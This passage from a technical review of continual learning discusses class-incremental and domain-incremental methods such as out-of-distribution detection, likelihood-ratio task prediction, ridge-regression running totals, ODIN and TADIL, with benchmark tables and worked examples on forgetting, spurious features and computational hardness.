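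$$-\ln\frac{q_r}{\sum_k q_k} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{\sum_{k\ne r} q_k}{q_r}\right) \le \frac{\sum_{k\ne r} q_k}{q_r}$$

As the detectors improve, $q_r$ approaches 1, the other outputs approach 0, and the loss disappears. However, the errors add up, so the detectors have to improve as the learner meets more contexts. If the right detector outputs 0.9 and each of the others outputs 0.1, the right context gets a probability of 0.69 with five contexts and only 0.32 with twenty.

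According to a further theorem, good within-context prediction and good detection are necessary as well as sufficient for good class-incremental learning. An engineer doesn't have to build a separate detector to meet this requirement, because any good class-incremental model already contains a context predictor. Adding up the model's class probabilities within each context gives the probability of that context.

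The theorems also assume that contexts do not overlap. A photograph of a cat on a computer violates this assumption if cats and computers belong to different contexts. Blurry streams are less of a problem. If one batch contains dogs, cats and tigers and the next contains dogs, computers and cars, Kim and colleagues assign dogs to the first context and treat the later dogs as extra data for it. This works because the labels identify the dogs, but it would not help if the same picture needed a different label in each context.

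More importantly, the theorems describe an already trained model. They do not cover how to train it or how to prevent forgetting, a limitation stated in the paper. A detector trained on 0s and 1s must still reject 2s without having seen any.

### Better detectors in practice

To test the idea, Kim and colleagues started from HAT, which identifies the units that matter to each context and blocks later changes to them. HAT hardly forgets, but its classifiers are not trained to reject unfamiliar images, so the researchers replaced each classifier with CSI, a detector that learns partly by treating rotated copies of its training images as unfamiliar. Neither version used pretraining or stored images.

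| | CIFAR-10, 5 contexts | CIFAR-100, 10 contexts | CIFAR-100, 20 contexts | Tiny ImageNet, 10 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT, context known | 96.7% | 84.0% | 85.0% | 63.8% |
| HAT, context unknown | 62.7% | 41.1% | 25.6% | 29.8% |
| HAT with CSI, context known | 98.7% | 92.0% | 94.3% | 72.4% |
| HAT with CSI, context unknown | 87.8% | 63.3% | 54.6% | 47.1% |

With 20 contexts, HAT alone kept 30% of its correct answers when it wasn't told which context an input came from, while HAT with CSI kept 58%. CSI also improved accuracy within each context, so better detection explains most, but not all, of the gain. On CIFAR-100 with ten contexts, HAT with CSI beat the best replay method, which scored 53.7% with 2,000 stored images.

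Good separate detectors are not enough if their outputs are on different scales. The standard measure of a detector, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that it gives a random familiar input a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. Adding 100 to all of one detector's scores would not change its AUC, but would make its scores higher than the other detectors' scores on every input. In one case, adjusting the outputs lowered the average AUC from 88.3% to 87.1% but raised class-incremental accuracy from 45.3% to 51.8%, because it reduced a bias towards recent contexts. Rescaling each context's scores using stored images raised the accuracy of HAT with CSI from 54.6% to 58.0% in the 20-context test.

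### What "learnable" means

In *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) prove that class-incremental learning is learnable under certain conditions. This means that some algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as the number of examples grows.

Their first result is a formal version of the problem with 1s and 2s. Learning each context well by itself does not guarantee learning all the classes together, unless each context's model also learns to reject inputs from outside its context.

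The proof assumes that the learner forgets nothing, that the contexts do not overlap, and that the network could in principle solve everything perfectly. It also assumes that out-of-distribution detection is learnable, which earlier work had proved only under a further condition. If the contexts carry equal weight, the bound on the error grows in proportion to their number, so an excess error of at most 1% per context guarantees only that the excess error for ten contexts is at most 10%. The result does not cover online learning with blurry boundaries and gives no estimate of how much data is enough.

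### Comparing a context with its rivals

An ordinary detector has to reject everything outside its context, from handwriting to X-rays. A class-incremental learner has an easier problem, because it only has to decide between contexts it has learned. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, therefore use stored examples to estimate what the other contexts look like. Their method, TPL, scores context $t$ by the likelihood ratio

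$$\frac{p_t(x)}{p_{\text{others}}(x)}$$

where each $p$ is a probability density. A classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, implies that no other test separates two known distributions better.

Suppose a feature is normally distributed around 0 in every context, with a standard deviation of 1 in context $t$ and 0.1 in the others. A value of 0 is the most typical for context $t$, so an ordinary detector would accept it, even though it is ten times as likely under the other contexts. A value of 1 is less typical of context $t$ but almost certainly comes from it.

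If the contexts were equally common and their densities were known exactly in one shared feature space, the ratio would rank them in the same order as $p_t(x)$ alone. But in TPL each context has its own version of the features, so their densities are on different scales. Dividing two densities from the same space cancels their units, which makes the ratio easier to compare between contexts.

In practice, TPL replaces the densities with distances. It measures how close the image is to the nearest class mean in context $t$ and how far it is from stored images of other contexts. It then combines these distances with the context's highest raw class score. Adding the ratio raised HAT's average accuracy across five benchmarks from 63.4% to 71.3%, and the full method reached 76.2%.

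### Doing without stored images

Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether the stored images are necessary by comparing their method, BUILD, with a similar one called MORE. MORE trains each context's classifier with stored images from other contexts as examples of "none of these", then updates the earlier classifiers when new contexts arrive. BUILD trains each classifier only on its own context and applies an out-of-distribution test to the trained network.

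They tried 16 combinations of tests and scores. The table gives each method's best final accuracy, which is slightly optimistic because the choice depends on the test results.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 contexts | CIFAR-100, 10 contexts | CIFAR-100, 20 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | 90.2% | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| MORE without the later updates | 90.2% | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| BUILD | 89.9% | 73.5% | 69.0% |

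BUILD did about as well as MORE without storing any images, and took about half as long to train. Its best versions store the mean and covariance of the features as class templates, which fits van de Ven and colleagues' suggestion that a learner needs either replay or templates. But BUILD still reached 69.4% on CIFAR-100 with ten contexts when it used neither, only the energy score that LEEDS also uses. Replay and templates are therefore not the only ways to make contexts comparable, at least when all the classifiers start from the same pretrained encoder.

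Accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of score. With 20 contexts, the same trained MORE network reached 69.9% with one score and 1.6% with energy alone, probably because energy depends on the absolute level of the raw scores, and these levels differed between classifiers. Predictions kept coming from the wrong context, even though the network had retained what it learned about the classes.

### Running totals instead of gradient steps

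If the encoder is frozen, a learner can compare all its classes without replay, detectors or context predictions. The simplest way is to store the average feature vector of each class and assign a new image to the class whose average is nearest. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) points out that the final accuracy doesn't depend on the order of the data or its division into contexts, because no class average affects another.

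Ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights, can also learn from one context at a time. For each example, let $x$ be the feature vector and $y$ a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The learner keeps two running totals and calculates the weights from them:

$$G = \sum x x^{\top}, \qquad H = \sum x y^{\top}, \qquad W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} H$$

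Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $I$ is the identity matrix. When a new class arrives, its column in $H$ starts at zero, because every earlier example has a target of 0 for that class. Sums don't depend on order, so the weights are exactly those from ridge regression on all the data at once.

The two-weight example from earlier shows the difference. Gradient descent on A (input (1, 0), target 1) and then B (input (1, 1), target 0) stopped at (0.5, −0.5), which no longer solved A. The running totals are

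$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With no penalty, these give the weights (1, −1), which solve both contexts.

The encoder has to stay fixed, because otherwise the totals would come from features that the network no longer produces. The totals can also be large. VIS, a method from *Visual Branch is What You Need for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), expands each image's features to 15,000 numbers, so $G$ has about 225 million entries. The size of $G$ does not grow with the number of images.

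### How much comes from pretraining

These methods depend on an encoder that already separates classes it may never have been trained to classify. *Miles* (2026) reports that in four common pretrained encoders, images of the same class are much closer together than images of different classes. With random weights, distances within and between classes overlap, so distance is often not enough to identify an image's class.

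*AnaCP* (Momeni, Xiao and Liu, 2025) tested the same methods with two encoders of the same size. Both encoders were trained without class labels, MoCo-v3 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and DINO-v2 on a much larger collection of 142 million images. The AnaCP method uses formulas like those of ridge regression to pull each image towards its class average and push the averages apart. "Joint" is fine-tuning on all the classes at once. The figures are final accuracies after ten contexts.

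| Dataset | MoCo-v3: class averages | MoCo-v3: AnaCP | MoCo-v3: joint | DINO-v2: class averages | DINO-v2: AnaCP | DINO-v2: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 70.9% | 83.7% | 87.5% | 86.2% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.8% | 67.3% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| Birds (CUB) | 45.8% | 78.6% | 79.2% | 86.9% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
| Cars | 19.8% | 78.7% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 90.7% | 89.9% |

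On CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R and the bird dataset, class averages with the better encoder beat AnaCP with the weaker one. They do not on the car dataset, where the choice of method matters more. Much of the performance therefore depends on the encoder, and the learning method contributes more when the encoder separates the classes badly.

The gap between AnaCP and joint fine-tuning shows how much performance drops when the contexts are learned in sequence. With DINO-v2 the gap is at most about two points, and AnaCP outperforms joint fine-tuning on birds and cars. Joint fine-tuning is therefore a useful reference point but not an upper limit.

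Accuracy in this setting can also fall without forgetting. When Momeni and colleagues gave AnaCP the context, its accuracy on the first ten classes of CIFAR-100 was 98.7% at the start and 98.6% after all ten contexts. Without the context, its overall accuracy averaged 95.4% across the stages and ended at 92.2%, because each new context added more classes to choose from.

More recent results also vary widely with the data. Hu and colleagues gave every method the same encoder from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. RanPAC is an earlier ridge-regression method, and DualPrompt learns prompts by gradient descent.

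| Dataset | Class averages | DualPrompt | RanPAC | VIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions (UCF101) | 85.7% | 75.8% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.6% | 72.4% | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.5% | 66.7% | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Aircraft models | 48.1% | 25.8% | 60.3% | 66.5% |
| ObjectNet | 40.1% | 40.7% | 45.4% | 48.1% |

Class averages beat DualPrompt on eight of the nine datasets in the full comparison, so a learner trained with hundreds of gradient steps can do worse than simple averaging. VIS was the best method on all nine, but it still misclassified about a third of the aircraft images and half of the ObjectNet images.

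Pretraining can also expose a model to the test classes in advance, because ImageNet contains many of the classes that researchers use to test continual learning. Kim and colleagues therefore pretrained an encoder on ImageNet without the 389 classes that were similar or identical to those in their tests. L2P, the prompt method described earlier, did much worse with this encoder. It averaged 60.5% over five benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for a simple classifier based on class averages and a shared covariance.

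Lin and colleagues tested TPL under three conditions, which makes it possible to compare the effects of pretraining and method:

| Pretraining | Best earlier method | TPL | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 57.5% | – |
| ImageNet without similar classes | 73.7% | 76.2% | 81.3% |
| All of ImageNet | – | 85.2% | 87.1% |

Averaged over the same five benchmarks, TPL improved on the best earlier method by two or three points, while pretraining without the similar classes added almost 19 points and restoring those classes added another nine. Some of the nine-point gain may come from having more training images, but it was largest on Tiny ImageNet, whose classes come from ImageNet. With ten contexts, accuracy there rose from 67.2% to 83.9%, compared with 76.5% to 82.4% on CIFAR-100. A high score with a standard encoder, including SinglePrompt's 87.5% on Si-Blurry, is therefore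 weak evidence that a method could learn classes new to its encoder.

Methods based on running totals suit unlabelled streams in that they need class labels but no context boundaries. It therefore makes no difference whether contexts change suddenly or gradually. AnaCP and VIS are partial exceptions because they adapt their features on the first context and then freeze them, so they need to know when that context ends. The drawback of running totals is that they give old and new examples the same weight. If a company starts filing its "sales" emails under "support", thousands of old examples will keep biasing the classifier towards the old label.

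## Domain-incremental learning and the limits of generalisation

In domain-incremental learning, the contexts, often called "domains", all have the same possible outputs. For example, a car has to recognise pedestrians by day and by night. It could use one predictor for both, or identify the domain and then use a predictor trained for it.

### One predictor or several

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ a label and $c$ a domain. The best possible prediction without being told the domain is

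$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

If the same rule holds in every domain, $P(y \mid x, c)$ does not depend on $c$, and a single predictor can be as accurate as a separate predictor for each domain. The same is true if the rules differ but the domain can be identified from the input, for example from the darkness of a photograph. A large enough network trained on all the domains together could then learn to apply the right rule.

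Identifying the domain from the same input therefore adds no information. Separate predictors can still perform better in practice, because the learner can freeze each one when its domain ends, which prevents forgetting, and because a small network may lack the capacity for every domain. But each predictor learns from less data, and the learner may choose the wrong one.

Suppose that the right predictor has accuracy $a$, a wrong one has accuracy $b$, and the learner chooses correctly with probability $q$. If the wrong choices don't fall mainly on hard inputs, overall accuracy is

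$$q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

Suppose a learner uses a separate predictor for each domain and identifies the domain correctly with probability $q$. If its accuracy is $a$ when it identifies the domain correctly and $b$ when it doesn't, it outperforms a single predictor with accuracy $s$ only when $q$ is above $(s-b)/(a-b)$. With $a$ = 90%, $b$ = 50% and $s$ = 80%, the learner has to identify the domain correctly more than 75% of the time.

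### ODIN: a new phase when the loss rises

Gunasekara, Gomes and colleagues, in *Adaptive Neural Networks for Online Domain Incremental Continual Learning*, introduced ODIN, a method that finds domains for itself and stores no old images. It works as follows:

1. A small image network trains on each batch as it arrives, while the change detector ADWIN monitors its loss.
2. When ADWIN detects a rise in the loss, ODIN puts a frozen copy of the network in a pool and starts a new phase. The original network keeps training.
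3. A simple classifier learns to predict the phase from image features, which come from a frozen pretrained network.
4. For a test image, all the networks in the pool vote. Each vote counts in proportion to the probability that the classifier gives to that network's phase.

The researchers tested ODIN on three streams. CORe50 shows ten kinds of object in 11 recording sessions, eight indoors and three outdoors, and each session is a domain. The second stream contains CIFAR-10 photographs and the third contains MNIST digits. Both have four domains, each with a different image rotation (0°, 90°, 180° or 270°). The table shows final accuracy. The replay methods stored 1,000 images.

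| Method | CORe50 | Rotated CIFAR-10 | Rotated MNIST | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, always using the right network | 69% | 49% | 97% | 72% |
| ODIN, boundaries given in training | 66% | 44% | 80% | 63% |
| ODIN, boundaries detected | 52% | 44% | 69% | 55% |
| Replay, balanced using domain labels | 65% | 42% | 84% | 64% |
| Replay without domain labels | 61% | 27% | 78% | 56% |
| EWC, boundaries given | 47% | 42% | 52% | 47% |

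ODIN loses nine points on average when it has to choose the network, and another eight when it also has to detect the boundaries. Without domain labels, ODIN and replay perform about equally, so ODIN's main advantage is that it doesn't store images. EWC did badly, as it had in the 2022 comparison.

Detected boundaries also raised average forgetting from 3 to 14 points. One likely reason is that ODIN freezes its copy only when it detects a change, which may be too late. Gunasekara and colleagues also point out that the loss may not rise if the new domain resembles the old one. A better detector might recover some of the lost accuracy. Yuan and colleagues later reported perfect detection of domain changes on CORe50 with a very large frozen encoder.

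The accuracy lost to a wrong choice can be worked out from another test, in which ODIN chose a network at random. A random choice is right once in 11 times on CORe50 and once in four on the other streams, so the average accuracy of the wrong networks can be inferred. The last two rows show how often ODIN needed to choose correctly to match replay with domain labels, and how often it seems to have chosen correctly when it used only its top choice.

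| | CORe50 | Rotated CIFAR-10 | Rotated MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the right network | 69% | 49% | 97% |
| Accuracy of a wrong network (inferred) | 42% | 33% | 32% |
| Correct choices needed to match replay | 85% | 56% | 80% |
| Correct choices made (inferred) | 75% | 44% | 71% |

Choosing the wrong network lowers accuracy by about 65 points on the digits but only 16 on the rotated photographs, where even the right network performs poorly. Weighted voting reduces this loss by giving the right network some influence when it isn't the top choice, and it raised mean accuracy from 60% to 62%.

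Rotated pictures are an artificial test, and Neuwirth-Trapp, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RICO* that synthetic, simplified benchmarks often obscure how well incremental learning performs in the real world.

### TADIL: comparing batches with stored domains

In *TADIL*, Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues (2023) identified domains in real driving images without labels. For each batch, TADIL turns the images into vectors with a frozen CLIP encoder, groups similar vectors, and keeps the ten nearest to the centre of each group. It then uses the maximum mean discrepancy to compare these with the vectors stored for each known domain, starting with the most recent.

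If the batch differs from every stored domain, TADIL stores it as a new one and adds a new output layer to the image classifier. Otherwise it uses the output layer of the matching domain. A small classifier trained on the stored vectors checks the match.

The data were 20,000 labelled images from the SODA10M driving dataset, divided into six periods that alternate between day and night. Bravo-Rocca and colleagues combined TADIL with EWC, replay and Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which trains a network to keep its old outputs while it learns from new data. The table shows the published accuracies, averaged over the six periods.

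| Training method | Boundaries known, no domain labels | Boundaries known, TADIL | Unlabelled stream, TADIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 69.5% | 76.8% | 75.3% |
| LwF | 61.5% | 74.3% | 72.7% |
| Replay | 74.7% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

TADIL identified the domain of every batch correctly, so its accuracy was identical to accuracy with the true domain labels in all 54 published comparisons. These comparisons cover six periods, three training methods and three kinds of stream.

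The method misidentified some images, but it used the most common answer in each batch. Voting helps for the same reason that COIN and SPIRE benefit from collecting evidence over several steps. But voting works only if the whole batch comes from one domain. It can't help with a single test image, and it could mislead the learner in a blurry stream, where a batch may mix domains.

Bravo-Rocca and colleagues assume that with $K$ domains, the vote will pick the right one if more than $1/K$ of the images are identified correctly. This is true for two domains but not for more. With six domains, the right one could get 20% of the votes and lose to a wrong one with 50%.

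The unlabelled test compared TADIL with a weak baseline, a single predictor retrained only on the daytime periods, so the baseline's poor results at night don't show that identifying the domain was necessary. Even so, the baseline did better in some cases. With EWC, its accuracy on the first daytime period was 70%, compared with 60% for TADIL, possibly because it kept learning from later days, whereas TADIL treated each day as a separate domain with its own output layer.

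### Product changes in a factory

*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies a real domain-incremental problem at Bosch. A model had to support maintenance decisions as 25 product configurations entered production over five years, while older configurations stayed in use. The machines produced too much sensor data for Bosch to store it all and retrain the model repeatedly.

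Continual learning methods made better predictions than fine-tuning, domain adaptation, online learning and separate models for each configuration. Cost-related indicators were more than 40% lower than with these baselines. Some of the savings may come from robust optimisation, which the approach also used to find decisions that work well under unfavourable conditions.

The configurations must have been labelled in the data, because otherwise nobody could have trained a separate model for each one. The study is therefore good evidence that retaining knowledge has practical value, but not that a learner could detect a new configuration by itself. On an unlabelled stream, errors in detection and identification could reduce the savings, as they reduced ODIN's accuracy.

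The Bosch result also suggests that the configurations had enough in common to make sharing knowledge between them useful. A learner can share most of its knowledge and still specialise a little. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes such a method for chip factories, where a model predicts the properties of a silicon wafer from sensor readings.

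In this method, one shared model makes the prediction and small adapters correct it. One adapter handles changes in the sensor readings, and another handles errors shared by wafers from the same equipment. For instance, if wafers from one chamber are always 2 nanometres thicker than predicted, the second adapter only has to learn to add 2. Choosing the wrong correction would do much less harm than choosing the wrong model. However, this method also relies on a label identifying the equipment that processed each wafer, which the factory knows.

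### Features that work in only one domain

A predictor can learn its current domain perfectly by relying on features that don't generalise. *Continual Feature Selection* (Lesort, 2022) gives the example of a learner that has to tell cars from bikes when all the cars so far are red and all the bikes white. Colour is then a "local spurious feature", which predicts the label in the current context but not across the whole stream.

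For example, suppose a linear model has one weight for shape and one for colour, and the target $y$ is +1 for a car and −1 for a bike. In the first domain, the shape input is $y$ and the colour input is $2y$, so colour is the stronger signal. In the second domain, the cars are white and the bikes are red, so the colour input becomes $-2y$. The model starts with both weights at zero and trains on each domain in turn until it fits the data.

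| Weights | Shape | Colour | Output for a car, domain 1 | Output for a car, domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After domain 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| After domain 2 | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Using shape only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After training on the first domain, the model classifies every example from that domain correctly but would get every example in the second domain wrong. Nothing in the first domain shows that colour is unreliable. Freezing the weights would prevent forgetting, but the model would still fail on the second domain.

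Lesort argues that methods such as EWC can make this problem worse, because they protect the weights that the misleading feature depends on. Some forgetting can therefore be useful. This is plausible, though the experiments did not include EWC. Replay avoids the problem in the example, because a learner trained on both domains at once will rely on shape alone.

Lesort used a class-incremental test with a frozen encoder to show that local features can hurt accuracy without any forgetting. Lesort trained a separate linear classifier on each of five contexts, then froze it. Accuracy was good when predictions were limited to the classes of a single context, but fell considerably when they could be any class from all five.

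Choosing among more classes is harder anyway, so Lesort repeated the test with class averages, which don't select features, and accuracy fell much less. Correcting for differences in scale between the classifiers did not remove the gap. Lesort concludes that the original classifiers had relied on features that worked only within their own context, and that a good encoder does not prevent this.

### When the same input needs different answers

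Sometimes no feature works in every domain. In the rotated digits, an upright 9 looks much like an upside-down 6, so the correct label for nearly the same image is "9" in one domain and "6" in another. The linear example with opposite targets had the same problem.

A predictor that doesn't know the domain then has a higher minimum loss than one that does. With the negative log-probability as the loss, the difference is

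$$H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C) = I(Y; C \mid X)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, and $I(Y; C \mid X)$ is the information that the domain $C$ adds about the label $Y$ when the input $X$ is known. Suppose there are only two classes, and two equally common domains always give opposite labels to the same inputs. The difference is then $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, and no single predictor can get more than half the labels right on average.

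Separate predictors don't solve this if the learner uses the same input to choose between them, as ODIN does. The missing information has to come from somewhere else, such as a context label, feedback or nearby inputs. For example, the learner could tell from a batch of other digits whether the pictures were upside down, so a vote like TADIL's could help.

### Perfect memory and computational hardness

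Even when one set of parameters works in every context, a learner may not be able to find it. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) studied what a learner would need to find such a set every time.

They start with a pass-or-fail standard, for example that no prediction may be wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $S_t$ be the set of all parameter settings that meet the standard on the data from context $t$. A learner is optimal if, after every context and for every possible sequence, its parameters $\theta_t$ meet the standard on all the contexts so far:

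$$\theta_t \in S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_t$$

Finding a point in this intersection is at least as hard as deciding whether the sets overlap. For some families of complicated sets, that decision is NP-complete, so optimal continual learning is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

We can infer little about typical streams from worst-case hardness. Fitting a small neural network to a fixed dataset can also be NP-hard, yet gradient descent often works well. Knoblauch and colleagues ask whether approximate methods with guarantees might exist.

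Their claim that even simple linear models are hard also needs a qualification. With a limit of $\varepsilon$ on each error, every example gives two linear inequalities for the weights. A learner that keeps all these inequalities can find weights that satisfy them by solving a linear programme, which takes polynomial time. Any difficulty in this example must therefore come from something other than finding the weights once the data are stored.

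The second result concerns memory. Knoblauch and colleagues group together parameter settings that would pass exactly the same contexts. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one setting from every group that past contexts have not ruled out. It needs a setting from each because a future context might rule out all but one of these groups.

The earlier two-weight model shows why. Context A had the input (1, 0) and the target 1, so any weights of the form $(1, w_2)$ solve it. A learner that stores only its current weights, (1, 0), has no record that the second weight can change without affecting performance on context A. It needs that information to find the joint solution, (1, −1), when context B arrives.

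A learner can sometimes have perfect memory without storing every example. Here it only has to remember the equation $w_1 = 1$. If a linear model can fit every context exactly, the running totals from ridge regression store all such equations in a fixed amount of space. A neural network has no comparably compact exact summary of past data.

The memory theorem also assumes that the range of possible contexts is wide enough for some sequence to rule out every group but one. If the only possible contexts were day and night, the learner might need to remember much less. Knoblauch and colleagues say that their results can be adapted to learners that receive context labels, so labels don't remove the difficulty.

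"Optimal Continual Learning Has Perfect Memory and Is NP-hard" presents its theorem as an explanation of why replay usually works better than penalties on parameter changes. This makes sense, because replay keeps more information about the past. But the theorem doesn't compare approximate methods, and a buffer of 500 images isn't perfect memory.

The standard also applies only to contexts the learner has already seen, so after the first domain in the car example, the weights that rely mostly on colour count as optimal.

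### Accuracy in domains the learner has never seen

Remembering old domains and coping with new ones are different abilities, and Lesort's main experiment measured both. It divided CIFAR-10 photographs into two classes, means of transport (including horses) and other animals. A small coloured square in each training image revealed the class. The colours changed in each of ten domains, and the final test images had no squares.

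After training on one domain, a network was almost perfect on new images with that domain's squares but close to random on images without them, a failure that testing only retention would not have revealed.

Training on all ten domains helped only partly. When every training image had a square, average accuracy on images without squares stayed below 70%, compared with 96.7% for a network trained on ordinary images. Networks sometimes reached a good solution during the sequence but then lost it.

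Lesort also tried five methods designed to find features that hold in every domain, using replayed images to represent the earlier domains. Three of them did better than plain replay when all the images had squares, but ordinary fine-tuning and plain replay did best when 75% of the images or fewer had them. A network pretrained on CIFAR-100 did much better because it had already learned to ignore such marks. Ignoring the squares works because they are meaningless, but the colour of a real object might matter, and there is no way to know in advance whether an encoder should ignore it.

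Separate predictors don't guarantee better generalisation, since a new domain may not suit any of them. Recombining modules, as some gated networks do, helps only if the new domain is made of parts found in earlier domains.

A standard forgetting score can also miss damage in domains the learner already handled. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tests driving planners, models that choose a car's path, over a series of updates. In simulations where the planner controlled the car, one planner had a backward transfer of −0.007, so there was no detectable forgetting by this measure, but its final driving score was 0.135 lower than before the updates.

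Backward transfer doesn't include most of this loss, because the score had already fallen by 0.130 immediately after the planner learned each group of driving scenarios. The 95% interval for backward transfer ran from about −0.10 to +0.09, so the experiment doesn't rule out moderate forgetting as well.

The result also depended on the measure. When the researchers compared the planned paths with recorded ones instead, the average position error fell by about 1.1 metres, then rose by about 1.2 metres as later updates arrived.

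*ContinualDrive* also measured how each update affected scenarios outside the group the planner was learning. In the main run, an update changed success to failure, or failure to success, in 26% to 29% of these scenarios on average. The overall success rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points, because most of the gains and losses cancelled out.
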